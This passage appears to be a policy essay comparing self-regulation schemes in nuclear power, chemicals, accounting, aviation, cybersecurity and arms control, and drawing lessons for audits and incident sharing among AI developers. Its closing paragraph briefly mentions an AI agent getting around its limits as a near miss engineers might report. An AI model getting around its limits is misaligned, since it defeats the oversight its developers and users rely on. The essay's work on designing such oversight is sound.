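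About every two years, an INPO team spends around two weeks at each plant. The team, made up of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators, watches control-room shifts, maintenance and training and compares them with INPO's written standards. It reports its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5. The company commits to corrections, which the next team checks. A team of 15 spends about 1,200 working hours on site, not counting the plant staff's time.

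INPO also analyses incidents from every plant and sends recommendations to all operators. Its reviewers then check whether each operator has acted on them. AI developers could pair warnings with reviews in the same way, because a warning helps only if its recipients act on it.

INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives see how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. The insurer that the operators jointly own considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC carried out an inspection and ordered a shutdown.

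Criticism from peers was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The utility's top executives left early the next year, after INPO's president condemned their performance.

The best-known account of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes self-regulation in the industry as a surprising success. The book draws on well over one hundred interviews, so it's a strong source on how the pressure worked from the inside. Its title comes from a remark by INPO's founding chairman that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008). He meant that an accident at any American plant would affect all the others.

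American nuclear reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one in 2000. Output does not directly measure safety, but frequent shutdowns strain equipment and operators.

INPO is only one possible cause. The regulator also changed, and an NRC review published ten years after the accident describes substantial changes that followed recommendations from a presidential commission and other studies. About two-thirds of the gain in output came in the 1990s, when several states began opening their electricity markets to competition and owners stood to lose more from each idle day. Some weak plants also closed, which would have raised the average even if the remaining plants had not improved.

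Nobody can separate these causes properly, because every American operator joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, make this point about concentrated industries in general. A scheme that all the leading AI developers joined on the same day would have the same problem. Starting the duties a year apart for different members would allow a comparison between those whose duties had begun and those whose duties had not.

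Peer reviewers also missed a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage in time. The two organisations still work closely, and they prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety together. This cooperation gives the regulator access to the industry's knowledge, but it could also lead both organisations to overlook the same problems.

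### Chemicals and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the American industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices.

The codes specified what processes companies should have, but not how far they should cut pollution. King and Lenox note that a company could have met the waste-reduction rule with a programme to use less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but hadn't done so by the time of the study.

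King and Lenox tested whether the gentle approach worked, using the emissions that factories had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. They added up each factory's releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
2. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far above or below the prediction it was.
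3. They averaged these gaps for each company, so that a company in a naturally dirty business did not look worse for that reason alone.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

The data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that removes fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because few companies joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership had no detectable benefit, since the evidence of harm is thin.

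Members' yearly rate of improvement rose by less than two percentage points after 1990, while non-members' rose by about 11. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. Without the comparison with non-members, the association could have presented the industry's results as proof of success, because total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

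Their models explain only a small part of the differences between companies, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more accurately. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for companies' reasons for joining, using data on 3,278 plants. An earlier version with fewer plants found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size among members. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

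The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on the method. Still, the programme may have made members more careful about accidents, which endanger their own workers and make the news, than about routine pollution.

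King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would make the programme work, and the association introduced them in 2005. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), accredited auditors visited each member's headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but they did not require any particular level of emissions.

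Certification seems to have changed little. In the published version of that study (2019), the researchers found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) followed 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they give little support to the idea that an outside auditor is enough. An AI auditor who confirms only that a developer has a testing policy might achieve equally little.

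Responsible Care did apparently help the industry with investors. Barnett and King studied share prices in the five days after chemical accidents. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of the programme, and was negligible after the programme began. The losses shrank mainly when the accident was at a member company.

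This is both an encouragement and a warning for anyone designing a reporting and audit scheme. Fear of a rival's accident is one of the main reasons to join. If membership reassures investors before members become more careful, the pressure from that fear weakens while the danger stays the same.

### Accounting and the fall of Arthur Andersen

From 1988 to 2003, American accounting firms that audited public companies had to let other accountants review them every three years. The review could be done by a team from the profession's institute, a team from a private association, or another accounting firm of the reviewed firm's choice.

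The institute banned reciprocal reviews because it feared collusion. If firm A reviewed firm B, B could not review A. The cross-tests between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 would have broken this rule. Three developers could comply by forming a ring, in which A checks B, B checks C and C checks A, but two developers on their own could not.

Peer reviewers interviewed a firm's staff and read a sample of its working papers, then published an opinion. Critics thought firms could hide problems with better paperwork, and that reviewers would go easy on one another. In 2002 the programme's oversight board acknowledged the common view that peer review meant "you scratch my back, I'll scratch yours".

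Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether reviewers' opinions of accounting firms contained useful information. They reasoned that companies would move towards firms with good opinions and away from those with bad ones only if they believed the reviews. Their sample contained 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of these, one accounting firm reviewed another.

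| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients over 12 months | Firms that gained / lost clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 / 29 |
| Weaknesses, but none serious | 507 | −0.3% | 71 / 70 |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 2 / 12 |

Hilary and Lennox found no sign that clients were already leaving firms with poor reputations in the year before the opinions came out. Clients also reacted only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients that the federal securities regulator had accused of misleading accounts, which suggests that the opinions were accurate as well as influential.

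Firms received less favourable opinions, on average, when their reviewer was a competitor, which for smaller firms meant one with an office within 50 miles. This eases the concern about collusion but raises the possibility that competitors exaggerate faults. Hilary and Lennox found little sign of exaggeration, because none of the reviewed firms disputed the findings in its required letter to the institute.

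The study provides much less evidence about large firms. The median firm had 25 staff and one public-company client, and only seven firms in the sample were national. Hilary and Lennox also left out Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, because its review finished as the scandal over Enron's accounts was breaking. Frontier developers are few, large and well known to one another, so they resemble the national firms more than the typical firm in the sample.

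Deloitte & Touche, another of the five largest firms, gave Andersen a favourable peer review around the end of 2001, about a month after Enron went bankrupt. The programme's rules kept reviewers away from audits under litigation, so a peer could approve a firm's general system without opening the files that mattered most. AI developers now face lawsuits over their own incidents. If their lawyers insisted on the same exclusion, an auditor could not examine the incidents that rivals most need to understand.

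In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a 2007 PCAOB speech, describes this as the last step in a move from a hands-off approach to negotiated oversight of self-regulation, and then to independent oversight under a statute. Lennox and Pittman (2010) show that the board still used reports from the older peer reviews to choose weaker firms for its first inspections.

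Public inspection also has problems. By law, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm addresses them within a year, so clients lost some of the information that peer reviewers used to publish. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff used stolen lists of planned inspections to improve their files before the inspections. An evaluator that plans surprise checks on AI developers would have to keep its schedule secret too, especially when its staff leave to join those developers.

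### Incident reports in aviation and cybersecurity

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their landing instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. This closely resembles what happened in the summer of 2026, when several AI developers had break-ins from one faulty test setup.

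The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report near misses and mistakes to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names before sharing the lessons, and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. The aviation regulator pays for the system but has agreed not to use the reports to penalise anyone, unless they involve a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the regulator learns of the violation another way.

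The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year. NASA warns that these numbers can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. No one can say how many crashes the system has prevented either, because other safety changes happened over the same period. The government began requiring airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground at about the time the system began, and engines, radar and training have all improved since.

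Groups that share information about hacking have had more trouble getting members to contribute. American banks set up one of the first industry sharing centres in 1999, and many other industries followed. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security opened an automated exchange, under a law that protected companies from lawsuits over what they shared. By mid-2018 about 190 organisations outside the federal government reportedly received its data, but only six sent any. Between 2020 and 2022 the amount of information in the exchange fell by 93%, largely because one major contributor stopped sharing, according to the department's inspector general.

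An exchange can still be useful if most members only read warnings, since one warning may protect everyone else. But each company sees different attacks, and members can't learn from the exchange about attacks seen only by companies that don't report.

Both systems protect the sender, so protection alone can't explain the difference. A pilot who reports a mistake benefits personally, because the report may save their licence, whereas a company that reports an attack uses staff time and mostly helps others. This strengthens the case for giving contributors a direct benefit, such as access to test datasets.

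### New START's equal inspections

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It gave each country the same right to make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's bases. The two governments had carried out 328 inspections, close to the maximum, by the time they suspended the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

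The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions on flights and visas stopped its own inspectors from making return visits, which the United States disputed. Whoever was right, equal quotas do little for a side that believes it can't use its share. An AI developer could make a similar complaint if a rival gave the developer's testers valid accounts but kept changing the software they needed.

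Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The breakdown came from the conflict over Ukraine, as no inspector had caught either side with hidden warheads. The retaliation left both governments knowing less about each other's arsenals.

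The two countries kept notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. These notices reduce the risk that one side mistakes a test for an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise put urgent incident warnings in a separate contract, so that the warnings would continue even if a lawsuit or a commercial dispute ended their cross-tests.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

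The more successful schemes tended to share four conditions: members suffered from one another's failures, someone outside could punish a member, skilled people did the reviews, and members could report mistakes without serious harm to themselves.

| Scheme | Shared harm | Outside enforcement | Skilled reviewers | Protected reports | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong | Regulator and insurer | Staff of other operators | Confidential ratings | Large improvement with several possible causes |
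| Responsible Care before 2005 | Moderate | Little | Mostly self-assessment | Self-assessments sent to the association | No faster cuts in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
| Accounting peer review | Moderate | Some, through clients and regulators | Practising accountants | No, opinions were public | Informative on average, but missed Andersen's failure |
| Aviation reporting | Moderate | Regulator | NASA analysts | Strong | Heavy use, effect on crashes unknown |
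| Federal cyber exchange | Moderate | None | Mostly automated | Legal protection | Few contributors |
| New START | Extreme | None | Professional inspectors | Confidential data | Nine years of inspections, then collapse |

These six cases are well known, not a random sample. Four conditions that can each be present or absent allow 16 combinations, so six cases can't show which condition matters most. Only the chemical studies compare members with outsiders, and those companies chose whether to join. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, which were already under pressure to change. The conditions are therefore reasonable guesses to test, and a scheme that met all four could still fail.

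The incidents of 2026 showed that one AI developer's accident can harm the others. Competitors do not always gain enough business to offset that harm. Barnett and King cite an earlier study of car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company at fault. But a business that stops trusting one AI model can switch to another within days, so a rival's accident may also bring new customers. If several developers' shares trade publicly, researchers could measure the net effect using Barnett and King's method.

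AI developers fall furthest short on outside enforcement. Officials say California's reporting duty didn't cover even the Hugging Face attack, and neither the White House accord nor the planned standards authority has any announced penalties. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* identifies pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation as a feature of effective programmes, along with clear and impartial evaluation. AI developers do face a real threat of regulation, but Responsible Care also began under such a threat, and its members' emissions fell no faster than other companies'.

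New START lasted nine years without an outside enforcer, but this is weak evidence that AI developers could manage without one. The United States and Russia could watch each other's bases by satellite, and each knew that the other could quickly put warheads back on its missiles. A developer has no comparable view of how a rival uses its models internally.

Most of the AI industry's skilled people work for the companies that need checking. Nuclear operators could more easily lend staff to review one another's plants because they mostly sold electricity in separate regions at prices set by regulators, so a visitor from another plant had little reason to steal a secret or exaggerate a fault. King and Lenox list this weaker competition among the reasons INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not. An LSE article on accounting oversight reports the common argument that government inspectors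 are more independent but less expert. For AI developers, a team of independent evaluators that borrows one or two engineers from a company not under review would be closer to INPO's model than a team made up entirely of a rival's staff.

A court can still order a developer to hand over a rival's warning, so reports are not fully protected. Confidentiality matters more for a company's own admissions than for an auditor's conclusions. Pilots would probably report far fewer mistakes if their names were public. Auditors' opinions on company accounts influenced clients because anyone could read them.

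The aviation system also protects individuals, and no current arrangement between AI developers does the same. An engineer who notices that an agent has got around its limits may fear losing their job, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over outside contacts. Members could let their engineers report near misses directly to a neutral body with no power to punish. Each company would promise not to discipline an engineer for an honest mistake reported within ten days, and the body would remove names before sharing the lesson with the other developers.
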